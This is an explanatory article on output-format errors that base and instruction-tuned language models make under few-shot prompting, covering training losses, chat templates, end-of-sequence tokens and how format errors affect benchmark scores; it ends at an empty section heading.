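# How base and instruction-tuned language models fail under few-shot prompting, and what tuning does to output-format errors

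## Base models, tuned models and few-shot prompts

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, uses web pages, books and code to produce a base model. Later stages train the base model on instructions, preferences between answers and problems with checkable solutions, producing the tuned models behind chat products. Both kinds of model can take a few-shot prompt, which contains several solved examples followed by an unsolved case, and both can solve the case but return the answer in the wrong form, for instance by continuing past the answer or ignoring the layout of the examples. Tuning might remove these output-format errors, replace them with others, or merely make the answers easier for a scoring program to read.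 Distinguishing these effects requires some knowledge of what each stage of training rewards and how the examples reach the model.

### Next-token prediction

Pretraining has a single objective. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. The loss falls when the model puts more probability on the token that actually came next, and every token in the document serves once as the target. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

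The pretraining loss does not refer to users or requests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on language models, gives the example of a prompt that ends with a question about the capital of France and the word "Answer:". A base model may well continue with "Paris", because texts like that usually do. It may also repeat the question, add a second one or write both sides of a conversation. These continuations are also plausible, and the loss has no separate penalty for them.

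### Why demonstrations work on a base model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the terms "few-shot", "one-shot" and "zero-shot". In the few-shot setting, the model receives K demonstrations, each a context with its completion, followed by a final context to complete. Its weights do not change. K was typically between 10 and 100, as many as fitted in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, and one or two line breaks separated the demonstrations. A one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt has none.

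Here is a small prompt of this kind, with three demonstrations, for turning café orders into a list that a till could read:

```
Order: two coffees and a bagel
Items: coffee=2; bagel=1

Order: three teas
Items: tea=3

Order: a muffin and four juices
Items: muffin=1; juice=4

Order: two teas, a bagel and a coffee
Items:
```

The wanted continuation is `tea=2; bagel=1; coffee=1`. The prompt contains no instruction. It never states that item names go in the singular, that quantities are digits, that a semicolon separates the entries or that they keep the order in which the customer named them. But the three finished lines all follow these conventions, and in ordinary text a pattern that has held three times usually holds a fourth. A correctly formatted answer is therefore the likely continuation, and a model trained only to continue text can produce it. (The same pattern also makes another "Order:"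 likely once the answer is complete.)

GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, show how demonstrations can convey the output format to a base model. A bare passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a base model gives some probability to longer continuations that are also good English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as fill-in-the-blank sentences, each followed by its missing word. With several of these as demonstrations, accuracy reached 86.4%, against 76.2% with none, though the zero-shot prompt also used a different layout. A single demonstration gave only 72.5%, and for the smallest model in the series the fill-in-the-blank prompt lowered accuracy by almost 20%. One example does little to establish a pattern, and a weak model may not pick up the pattern even from several.

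*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested how much the content of demonstrations matters, compared with their form, by replacing the correct labels in classification prompts with random ones. Accuracy dropped only marginally. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered more. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), however, accuracy collapsed to 12% or less when every demonstration carried the same label. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words. Both papers concern the choice of a label, so they apply to the café list only by analogy, but they suggest that demonstrations are very effective at setting the form of an output, even when that form makes no sense.

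### What each stage of tuning trains on

Supervised instruction tuning comes first. The data are pairs of a prompt and a desired response, sometimes strung together into longer conversations, and the objective is still next-token prediction. The change is in which tokens count. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the usual loss explicitly. In the notation of the pretraining loss above, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

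where $R$ is the set of positions that response tokens occupy. The model still reads the prompt, and the prompt still shapes its predictions, but predicting the prompt earns nothing. Suppose the café text turned up in both kinds of training. In pretraining every token would be a target, the customers' orders included. In instruction tuning the three demonstrations would sit inside the prompt and carry no loss at all; only the final list would. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes the same masking in its *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a model family for European languages.

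Some researchers depart from the masking convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instruction as well as the response, leaving out only the fixed markers around them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) weights prompt and response tokens separately, so the conventional loss is the special case where those weights are 0 and 1. It argues that giving responses full weight may overfit the model to common response patterns in the tuning data.

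Preference tuning works on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the recipe of *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented set of tuning stages for Llama models, four models drawn from a pool answer each prompt. GPT-4o then rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean becomes the chosen response $y_c$, and one of the lower-rated answers, picked at random, becomes the rejected response $y_r$. None of the four scales asks directly whether an answer copies the layout of examples. The most common training method on such pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

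$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the model, relative to its frozen copy, favours the chosen response over the rejected one. *Tulu 3* used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response, to counter a bias towards long answers. An older route, which Google took for its first Gemma models, trains a separate reward model on the preferences and then applies reinforcement learning.

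The DPO loss includes every token of both the preferred and the rejected response. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO weights all tokens of the rejected response equally, regardless of which ones caused the rejection. If a rater rejected a café answer because of its chatty opening sentence, the rejected side of the loss would lower the probability of the correct quantities as well as that of the opening sentence.

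The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. The model writes its own response instead of imitating one from the training data, and a program checks it. The reward is a fixed amount (10 in that recipe) for a response that passes and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the training prompts included the same eight demonstrations that evaluators use, and the checker took the last number in the response as the answer. So this stage trained the model directly on few-shot prompts, unlike the other two stages as usually described.

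*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that all tokens in a response share its reward. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a newer version of the method in *Olmo 3*, their report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For each prompt, they sample a group of responses and credit every token with its response's reward minus the group's average. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every token's credit is zero and the group is dropped. Format affects this stage only through the checker. A response loses the reward if the checker cannot read its layout, but there is no penalty for any layout the checker accepts.

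### The end-of-sequence token

A model's vocabulary contains a special end-of-sequence token. Generation stops when the model emits this token, or when the program running the model finds some other stopping text or hits a length limit. Base models learn the token from the ends of documents. In an experiment on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents to a late part of pretraining and appended one such token to each. For a base model, the token therefore marks the end of a document, not the end of an answer, and the café prompt offers little reason to expect the document to end after the fourth list.

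Instruction tuning teaches a model to stop after its answer. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the loss covers everything from the marker that opens the response to the marker that opens the next user turn, including any token that closes the response. RLVR can reinforce this behavior. *Tulu 3* subtracted 10 points from any response that lacked an end-of-sequence token, the same number it awarded for a correct answer.

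Tuning can change the token that a model uses to end its output. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's pretrained Gemma 4 models end with an end-of-sequence token and the instruction-tuned ones with an end-of-turn marker, although they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. An evaluation program that checks only for the end-of-sequence token will not detect where the tuned model stopped.

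### Chat templates and two ways to show examples

Tuned models are trained on conversations in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. The report on the first *Gemma* (2024) models describes the same two purposes. It adds that a tuned model can produce coherent text without the template, but that such input is outside what it was trained on and will very likely give worse results.

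Base models mostly expect plain text. The base version of Gemma 3 4B has no chat template, even though the turn markers are already in its vocabulary, so *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) had to supply one before training it on conversations. A template can also add text that the user didn't type. For example, the Llama template printed in *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) states a knowledge cutoff and a date in its opening system turn, which holds general instructions and comes before the user's message.

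There are two ways to put the café prompt into a template. The first is to put the whole text in one user turn. The input is then a marker that opens the user's turn, the eleven lines exactly as printed above, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model starts generating after that last marker.

The second way splits the demonstrations into alternating turns. Each turn begins with a marker that identifies it as the user's or the model's, and each completed turn ends with a closing marker. The first user turn contains `Order: two coffees and a bagel`, a line break and `Items:`, and the model turn after it contains `coffee=2; bagel=1`. The tea and muffin orders follow the same pattern, with `tea=3` and `muffin=1; juice=4` in separate model turns. The last user turn contains the order for two teas, a bagel and a coffee, again with `Items:` at the end. The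 sequence ends just after the marker that opens the next model turn.

The same demonstrations give the model different evidence depending on how they are formatted. In a single block, they are text quoted by the user and separated by blank lines. In alternating turns, they look like the model's own earlier replies, and each ends with the token that should end the model's next reply. According to *Chat Templates*, a guide to the widely used evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness, switching on the chat template puts few-shot examples in alternating turns by default. It also removes the space that plain prompts place between "Answer:" and the answer.

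Some developers introduce chat markers before tuning, with mixed results. Ettinger and colleagues added them during midtraining, the late part of pretraining that uses selected data. The resulting base models kept emitting the markers in their answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. They attribute most of the drop to disrupted answer parsing, so the score of zero is weak evidence about the models' arithmetic. They removed the template from the midtraining data and used plain line breaks instead. The Laguna developers did introduce chat markers in midtraining. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the larger model's training became unstable until they gave each marker a better starting representation and a short warm-up.

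### Why the comparison stays within one family

Models from different developers differ in architecture, tokenizer, pretraining text and tuning, and a difference in their format errors could come from any of these. A base model and the tuned model made from it share everything up to the point where tuning began. Sebastian Raschka recommends comparing such pairs for this reason, and Google released both versions of the first *Gemma* models partly so that others could study the effect of tuning. Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developers published the checkpoint after each stage: base, supervised, preference-tuned and RLVR. If an error first appears after one stage, that stage is the likely cause, though each stage changes both the data and the objective.

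The inference holds only if both models are tested with the same demonstrations, stopping rule, and program for extracting the answer. The prompt template is harder to match, because plain text is unfamiliar to the tuned model and turn markers are unfamiliar to most base models.

The base model may also have seen instruction data before tuning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining, and according to the *Salamandra Technical Report*, the last phase of Salamandra's pretraining included prompts and completions joined by one of six separators. Such a base model has already seen many tasks in question-and-answer form, so comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of instruction data. Small gaps between scores may also be due to the random seed. *Tulu 3* reports that when the supervised stage of its 70-billion-parameter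 model was repeated with only the seed changed, the average score across benchmarks ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

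## What counts as an output-format error

An output-format error is an output that breaks the form a task requires, whether or not its content is right. For the café prompt, suppose the till accepts only a single line that follows the layout of the demonstrations, uses only the five names in them, and lists each ordered item once. The correct output is `tea=2; bagel=1; coffee=1`, and the table shows some ways to miss it.

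| Failure | Example output | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run-on | `tea=2; bagel=1; coffee=1`, a blank line, then `Order: a juice` | Text continues after the complete answer |
| Early stop | `tea=2; bagel=` | The output ends before the answer is complete |
| Empty output | (no text) | There is no answer |
| Answer in the wrong place | `Four items`, then the correct list on the next line | The till reads only the first line |
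| Broken structure | `tea=2, bagel: 1 coffee=1` | The separators are wrong |
| Missing item | `tea=2; coffee=1` | The list skips the bagel |
| Added text | `Sure! tea=2; bagel=1; coffee=1` | Unrequested words come before or inside the answer |
| Label outside the allowed set | `tea=2; pastry=1; coffee=1` | The till has no item called "pastry" |
| Copied content | `coffee=2; bagel=1` | This is the answer to the first demonstration |
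| Wrong answer in the right form | `tea=2; bagel=2; coffee=1` | The form is correct, but a quantity is wrong |

### Where the boundaries lie

A run-on contains the whole answer, so its only fault is the text after it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 28 models on causal reasoning and give a typical example. The prompt asked whether a causal effect could be identified. The model replied "Yes", then wrote another question of the same kind, answered it, and repeated that question and answer. Other studies classify format errors differently. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) puts all unnecessary content, including extra questions and unrelated answers, in one class and missing tags or brackets in another.

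Empty outputs can be common when the required answer is long. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from documents, they made up 40% of failures (41 cases). Nearly half of these empty outputs came from company financial filings, where the answer had 369 fields. An early stop can look the same as a missing item if the model stops between two entries. The output `tea=2; bagel=1` could be either, but in `tea=2; coffee=1` the model must have skipped an item.

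An answer in the wrong place may still be clear to a person. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is A", from which a program that looks for the letter at the start can't extract the answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) traced most failed extractions to final answers without the required box, and few to the program that parses the mathematics.

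A syntax check catches broken structure but not missing items. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which tests answers in JSON (a common data format with named fields), therefore separately counts invalid syntax, violations of the required field layout, and omitted fields. To find an omission, an evaluator has to compare the output with the input. In *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education* (2025), for example, Llama 3.1 8B left out part of a student essay it was supposed to segment and left some arguments unlabeled.

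*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes labels outside the allowed set from allowed labels written in a form the scoring script doesn't recognize. "Neutral" is outside the set if a task allows only positive and negative. "No-entailment" has an allowed meaning, but the paper's script recognized only spellings such as "non-entailment" and "not entail". In the café example, `pastry=1` is the first kind of error and `teas=2` is the second. A programmer could make the till accept `teas=2` by adding a line to its software.

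Copied content is a borderline case. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a prediction as copied if it is wrong and identical to one of the demonstrations' answers. Such an answer usually has the right form, so strictly speaking it is a wrong answer rather than a format error. It should still be counted separately because it came from the demonstrations. The definition misses partial copies such as `tea=3; bagel=1; coffee=1`, where only the first quantity comes from a demonstration.

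*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of partial copying. Each prompt defined made-up word endings for two attributes, such as size and number, and showed three of the four combinations. The model then had to produce the fourth on a new word. Applying the definitions gave a different answer than reusing an ending from the closest example. Six of 17 models put at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on the copied one. Model size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

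Models can also copy from instructions. Chen and colleagues illustrated the required JSON in their prompts with the placeholder value 0.1234. They recorded 61 cases in which a model gave that value as its answer to every question in a task. GPT-4 was among these models.

A wrong answer in the required format is not a format error, and it can be the most common failure. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, models that followed the required format more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of individual values wrong.

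### Splitting a score into readability and accuracy

Most evaluations report the share of all questions answered correctly and count an unreadable output as wrong. That score is a product:

$$\text{score} = r \times a,$$

where $r$ is the share of outputs that the answer extractor can read and $a$ is the accuracy among those outputs. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, call the score "end-to-end accuracy" and $a$ "conditional accuracy".

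In an invented example, a base model and its tuned version each process 1,000 café orders. The till can read 600 of the base model's outputs, and 480 of those are correct, so $r = 0.60$, $a = 0.80$ and the score is 0.48. It can read 950 of the tuned model's outputs, and 741 of those are correct, so $r = 0.95$, $a = 0.78$ and the score is 0.74. The tuned model's score is 26 percentage points higher, even though its accuracy among readable outputs is two points lower. If $a$ had stayed at 0.80, the change in $r$ would have added 28 points.

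*QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect in real results. It reports $r$ beside accuracy under the name "Valid Answer Rate". The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on different synthetic texts and tested them on the science subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One model scored 20.39% with 72.71% of its outputs readable, and another scored 30.26% with 99.45% readable. Dividing each score by its readable share gives an $a$ of about 28% for the first and 30% for the second, so most of the ten-point difference came from readability. Among the existing base models they also tested, Gemma 3 1B scored only 14.52% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because only 55.88% of its outputs were readable. Its $a$ was about 26%, roughly what guessing would give.

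The value of $r$ depends on the extractor as well as the model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) scores each output twice. The strict scorer accepts a letter only inside a well-formed answer tag, while the lenient one also accepts a bare letter, a letter followed by text, or an explicit phrase that gives the answer. Hanna and Feng had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions in free text and then matched each answer to one of the printed options. A matcher based on text similarity could score 921 of 1,140 answers, for an end-to-end accuracy of 59.21%, or about 73% of the answers it scored. With a language model as the matcher, end-to-end accuracy was 73.25%. (The part of a gain that disappears when one extractor reads both models' outputs in the same way is the format gain, which matters most for reinforcement learning.)

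Evaluators can also avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes this as the standard method for evaluations during pretraining, because the models could not always answer in a clean format. The method always gives $r = 1$, so it can't detect format errors.

### Why accuracy among readable outputs is biased

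$a$ can differ from the accuracy a model would have without format problems, because it covers only the readable outputs, and two models usually produce readable outputs for different inputs. Suppose half of the 1,000 café orders are short and half are long, and the base model mostly breaks the format on the long ones.

| | Short orders: correct / readable | Long orders: correct / readable | All: correct / readable |
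|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 430 / 500 (86%) | 50 / 100 (50%) | 480 / 600 (80%) |
| Tuned | 450 / 500 (90%) | 291 / 450 (65%) | 741 / 950 (78%) |

The totals are the same as before. The tuned model now does better on both short and long orders, but its $a$ is lower because far more of its readable outputs come from long orders. The bias can also go the other way, for instance if a model adds chatty remarks mainly to easy orders.

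The unreadable outputs have some accuracy $u$ of their own, which a person could measure by reading them. The accuracy of the content across all orders is

$$q = ra + (1 - r)u.$$

Since $u$ lies between 0 and 1, $q$ lies between 0.48 and 0.88 for the base model and between 0.74 and 0.79 for the tuned one. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone don't show which model understood more orders. Examining a sample of the unreadable outputs would narrow the ranges.

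How much this matters depends on the size of $1 - r$. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable outputs out of its accuracy figures, so it reports $a$. In a manual check of 500 responses, the extractor failed on 1.3%, so the bias is probably small. The paper justifies the exclusion by attributing the failures to the models and not to the parser, but that is a reason to count them as errors. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and outputs, is more cautious. Gemma-4-E4B appeared to improve on science questions under compression, but the readable share had risen from about 49% to 88%. The study therefore reports accuracy gains from compression only where at least 95% of the uncompressed outputs were readable, which rules out 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and setting.

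### Reducing errors and shifting them

Let $e$ be the share of outputs with at least one format error. Tuning *reduces* format errors if $e$ falls, and *shifts* them if the types of error make up different shares of all errors than before. Tuning can do either without the other. The share $e$ is not the same as $1 - r$, because a lenient extractor can read many outputs that have format errors, such as run-ons and chatty answers.

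Both happened in Chen and colleagues' comparison of davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version. They counted a broad class of errors called "limitation of instruction-following", which covers answers buried in explanations, "true" in place of "yes", and bare numbers where the prompt required JSON. Their "repetition" class is similar to the run-on.

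| Share of outputs | davinci | text-davinci-001 | Llama2 70B | Llama2-chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% |
| Instruction-following | 51.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 60.7% |
| Repetition | 40.7% | 1.5% | 26.9% | 17.5% |
| Mixed languages | 3.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% | 13.7% |

One output can have several of these errors, so the rows do not add up to $e$, but they do set limits on it. At least 51.1% of davinci's outputs had an error, since one type alone was that common. At most 13.3% of text-davinci-001's outputs had one, since its rates for all the types add up to 13.3%. The error rate therefore fell steeply. As a share of recorded errors, repetition fell from 43% to 11%, while instruction-following failures rose from 54% to 78%.

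The rate of instruction-following failures fell by about four-fifths after tuning, but their share grew because repetition fell faster. Tuning replaces one error with another only if the rate of some error type rises. In the Llama 2 pair, replies that mixed Chinese and English rose from 8.3% to 13.7%, while the other three types declined. It is uncertain whether the total fell, because the chat model's $e$ could be anywhere from 60.7% to 98.9%.

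These are averages over eight kinds of prompt, only some of which contained demonstrations. Adding one or three demonstrations made most models follow the answer format better, but caused some to start writing their own questions.

### Is a base model's first token its answer?

Calling an output an error assumes that the model was supposed to produce something else. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that evaluators can't assume this of a base model.

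1. A performance measure should match what a model's training optimized. If a tumor classifier does badly at guessing patients' gender, that reveals little about how a classifier trained for gender would behave.
2. Pretraining optimizes the probability of text and gives no separate credit for correctness.
3. Probable text includes wrong answers, even in good sources. Textbooks present mistakes in order to explain them, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in the training data of OLMo 2, including a common error in supply-and-demand analysis.
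4. A base model may therefore continue a question with a wrong answer without that being an attempt at the right one.
5. Evaluation programs commonly extract the first token or a short span and ignore the rest, so they cannot distinguish a failed attempt from a different kind of text.

They conclude that a wrong first token is not sound evidence of what a base model can't do, and that findings about base models' reasoning may not carry over to tuned ones. In their main example, a model continues a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". An extractor records C as the answer, although the full continuation rejects it. In the café, the equivalent would be a page from a training manual for new staff that reads `tea=2; bagel=1`, followed by "Wrong: the coffee is missing." The till would record a missing item, although the next sentence identifies the omission.

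Chan and colleagues also tested 13 base models. Half of the prompts had a valid form, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The other half gave "Sam made dinner" as the second premise, from which nothing follows about Ann's lunch. Most of the models usually completed both kinds by stating whichever clause of the first premise the second had not repeated. This fits the claim that a text pattern produced the valid conclusions too. But the experiment included no tuned models, so it doesn't show that tuning removes the pattern. Its prompts also contained no demonstrations.

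One objection is that demonstrations change what is probable, so after three correct lists, the model is unlikely to continue with a mistake and commentary. Chan and colleagues accept in a footnote that demonstrations could in theory solve the problem, but they argue that in practice the model may pick up only superficial patterns, such as the output format or how often each label occurs.

The evidence for the reply is clearest on output format. Long and colleagues compared outputs with and without five demonstrations. With demonstrations, almost all the answers that had disallowed or unreadable labels became readable, even when the demonstrations carried wrong labels. Gains in choosing the right label were small and unstable. All four models were instruction-tuned, so the result applies to base models only by analogy, but GPT-3's improvement on LAMBADA suggests a similar effect in a base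 model. If every demonstration puts its final answer directly after "Items:", the text the model produces there is probably an attempt at an answer too, which makes the textbook case unlikely. Chan and colleagues raise that case as a possibility but don't report how often it occurs.

The reply is weaker on correctness. The small effect of random labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* suggests that correct demonstrations add little beyond their form. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found a larger effect when it gave GPT-J, a base model, demonstrations with wrong labels. Accuracy fell, and on most datasets the gap between correct and wrong labels widened as the number of demonstrations grew. One test swapped the labels according to a fixed rule, which, unlike random labels, gives the model a wrong pattern to follow. So the correctness of demonstrations can affect which answer is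 probable, but it does not guarantee that the correct answer is the most probable one. Yang and colleagues' six copying models show this, since every example in their prompts was correct.

With demonstrations, an evaluator can reasonably treat the text after "Items:" as an answer, but demonstrations don't show whether a wrong answer reflects a lack of ability or a copied pattern. The first token can also mislead with tuned models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities matched the written answers of instruction-tuned models poorly. For example, the reply "A possible answer could be C" begins with the letter of option A but chooses C. For either kind of model, an evaluator can let the output continue and check whether the later text agrees with the first token.

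## Base models that continue the text instead of stopping at the answer

The pattern in the café prompt that causes a base model to produce the right layout also causes it to keep writing after the answer. After `tea=2; bagel=1; coffee=1`, the most likely continuation is another blank line, the word "Order:", an invented order and then a list for it.

For the output to contain the answer and nothing else, the model has to write the answer and then emit the end-of-sequence token. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the correct answer, the probability of this is

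$$P(\text{output is exactly } y) = p(y \mid x) \times s, \qquad s = p(\text{end} \mid x, y).$$

Demonstrations raise $p(y \mid x)$, but in plain text they tend to lower $s$, because each one is followed by another. If $s$ were the same after every list, the model would add $(1-s)/s$ orders on average before it stopped, which is one for $s = 0.5$ and 19 for $s = 0.05$.

Whether a model stops also depends on how the program picks tokens. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 40% and a line break 60%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the model never stops at that point, while with sampling it stops there 40% of the time. Many programs sample only from the $k$ most likely tokens, so the model can stop only if the end token is among them.

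How much a run-on affects the score depends on the extractor. If the extractor takes the first line after "Items:", it scores the answer normally. But an extractor that takes the last number in the output, as the *Tulu 3* checker did for GSM8K, picks up the answer to a question the model invented and may mark a correct response wrong.

### Longer outputs with five demonstrations

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) studied how tuning changes the variety of a model's outputs. They took the base and tuned versions of three models and sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. When the prompts contained five demonstrations, the base models often made their outputs longer by writing more question–answer pairs.

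The size of the effect can be calculated from two of the paper's measures, the total entropy of an output (its uncertainty, summed over all tokens) and the average entropy per token. Dividing the first by the second gives the mean output length. On the math prompts, the results are roughly as follows.

| Mean output length in tokens | Base, no demonstrations | Base, five | Tuned, no demonstrations | Tuned, five |
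|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 270 | 1,200 | 260 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 360 | 1,900 | 190 | 170 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 320 | 1,900 | 380 | 120 |

Demonstrations made the base models' outputs four to six times as long and the tuned models' outputs shorter. The extra length probably did not come from longer solutions, since the tuned models needed fewer than 200 tokens for the same problems. The base models also wrote more on coding prompts, where Gemma's mean rose from about 500 tokens to 2,700. But on story prompts, where the example answers were short, demonstrations shortened the output of Qwen's base model from about 350 tokens to 210.

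### A masked end-of-sequence loss

The value of $s$ depends on how well a model has learned where documents end. A fault in a training run at Baidu shows what happens when a model doesn't learn this. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained model on 200 billion tokens, of which 50% were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but the score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

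The lower BBH score may have come from output format rather than a decline in the multi-step reasoning that BBH tests. The model's mathematics scores had gone up, and the scorer required an exact match on about 94% of BBH's 6,511 questions. Accuracy fell even on multiple-choice questions, from 47.48% to 21.18%.

Li and colleagues therefore examined the outputs for the 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They compared each full response with the filtered text, the part that the evaluation program extracts and passes to the scorer. The filtered text should be only a few characters long, such as an option letter in brackets. The table gives their results, including those from a later run with the fault fixed.

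| | Starting model | After faulty training | After repaired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score, all questions | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Full response, 99th percentile | 2,545 characters | 4,638 | 2,372 |
| Filtered text, median | 3 characters | 96 | 3 |
| Filtered text, 90th percentile | 5 characters | 1,931 | 4 |
| Filtered text begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
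| Scorer accepts the text when it does | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the accuracy on these questions, which is 25.86% for the faulty model (69.25% × 37.34%) and 50.30% for the starting model. The share of responses that reached the correct answer rose by 19 percentage points while accuracy fell by 24, so on this measure, text after the answer accounts for the whole drop. When the faulty model's filtered text began with the correct answer, it also contained extra text 63% of the time, and the average addition across all such cases was 394 characters.

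The measure slightly overcounts correct answers followed by extra text. For example, it includes a response that concluded the answer was "(A) and (B)" when the key was (A). Such cases were probably rare, because the repaired model began with the correct answer just as often and the scorer accepted nearly all of its answers. At least one long output was not a run-on, because the model repeated the same phrase about a date and never reached an answer.

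Fewer than half of the additions were further BBH questions. About 60% began with a marker that opens a web document in Baidu's training data. One response correctly answered "Yes", then continued with the address and title of a page on a finance forum. The model seems to have learned that a document could end after the answer, but it started the next document without emitting the token that belongs between them.

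The training code explains why. The data contained end-of-sequence tokens in the right places, at the boundaries between documents, and they made up 0.1% of all tokens. But the code masked the loss at those positions. In the notation used for pretraining, the loss was

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t:\, x_t \neq \text{end}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model could read the end tokens in its input, but training never rewarded it for predicting one.

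Training with a mask of this kind weakens a model's existing tendency to stop. Let $z$ be the raw score that the model gives the end token, before the scores become probabilities, and let $p$ be the resulting probability. Where the correct next token is something else, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p$, so a training step lowers $z$. Where the end token is correct, the derivative is $p - 1$, so a step raises $z$. The mask removed all of the roughly 200 million cases where the end token was correct and kept all the others. This fits the results for the starting model, which could stop after an answer before the faulty training and mostly couldn't afterwards.

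For the repaired run, Li and colleagues restored the loss on that one token and kept the data, architecture, optimizer and other settings the same. The repaired model scored 66.44 on BBH, well above even the starting model. Scores also rose on some other tasks in which the model writes its answer: from 32.32 to 42.07 on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 42.74 to 46.47 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Run-ons may have lowered those scores before the repair too. MATH slipped from 43.04 to 42.30.

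These results come from one faulty training pipeline, so they don't prove that base models in general run on. The starting model and the repaired one also had no separate tuning stage, yet they almost never added text to a correct answer on these questions. The paper doesn't report how many demonstrations its BBH prompts contained, so it can't show how the rate of run-ons changes with that number. The prompts probably contained some, because some of the responses end with "So the answer is", the usual closing words of BBH's worked examples.

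### Early and empty outputs

A base model can also stop too soon. Cheng and colleagues found that the same models did this when prompts had no demonstrations, and they call it a "completion trap". The model treats the prompt as unfinished text and adds a short fragment, or it ends immediately because the text already seems complete.

One of their prompts described Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for an original solution to her problem. Llama's base model added a question about how Clara could decide what to do. Gemma's added that good ideas would earn partial credit and that creativity would count. Neither proposed a solution, but Gemma's continuation is quite plausible as the next line of an exam paper, where instructions often follow the question.

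The base models were especially likely to return empty outputs on coding prompts. In Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text, three backticks open a block of code and three more close it. When a prompt ended with the closing backticks, the base models frequently wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is likely because closing backticks often came at the end of a document in the training data. They deleted the trailing backticks from the prompts before running the evaluation. Otherwise, many empty outputs would have been counted as coding failures.

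Run-ons occur when the end token's probability is too low after the answer, and empty outputs occur when it is too high before the answer. Demonstrations help prevent empty outputs because they show that an answer comes next. With five demonstrations, the base models mostly avoided the completion traps.

### How the first words of an output affect the rest

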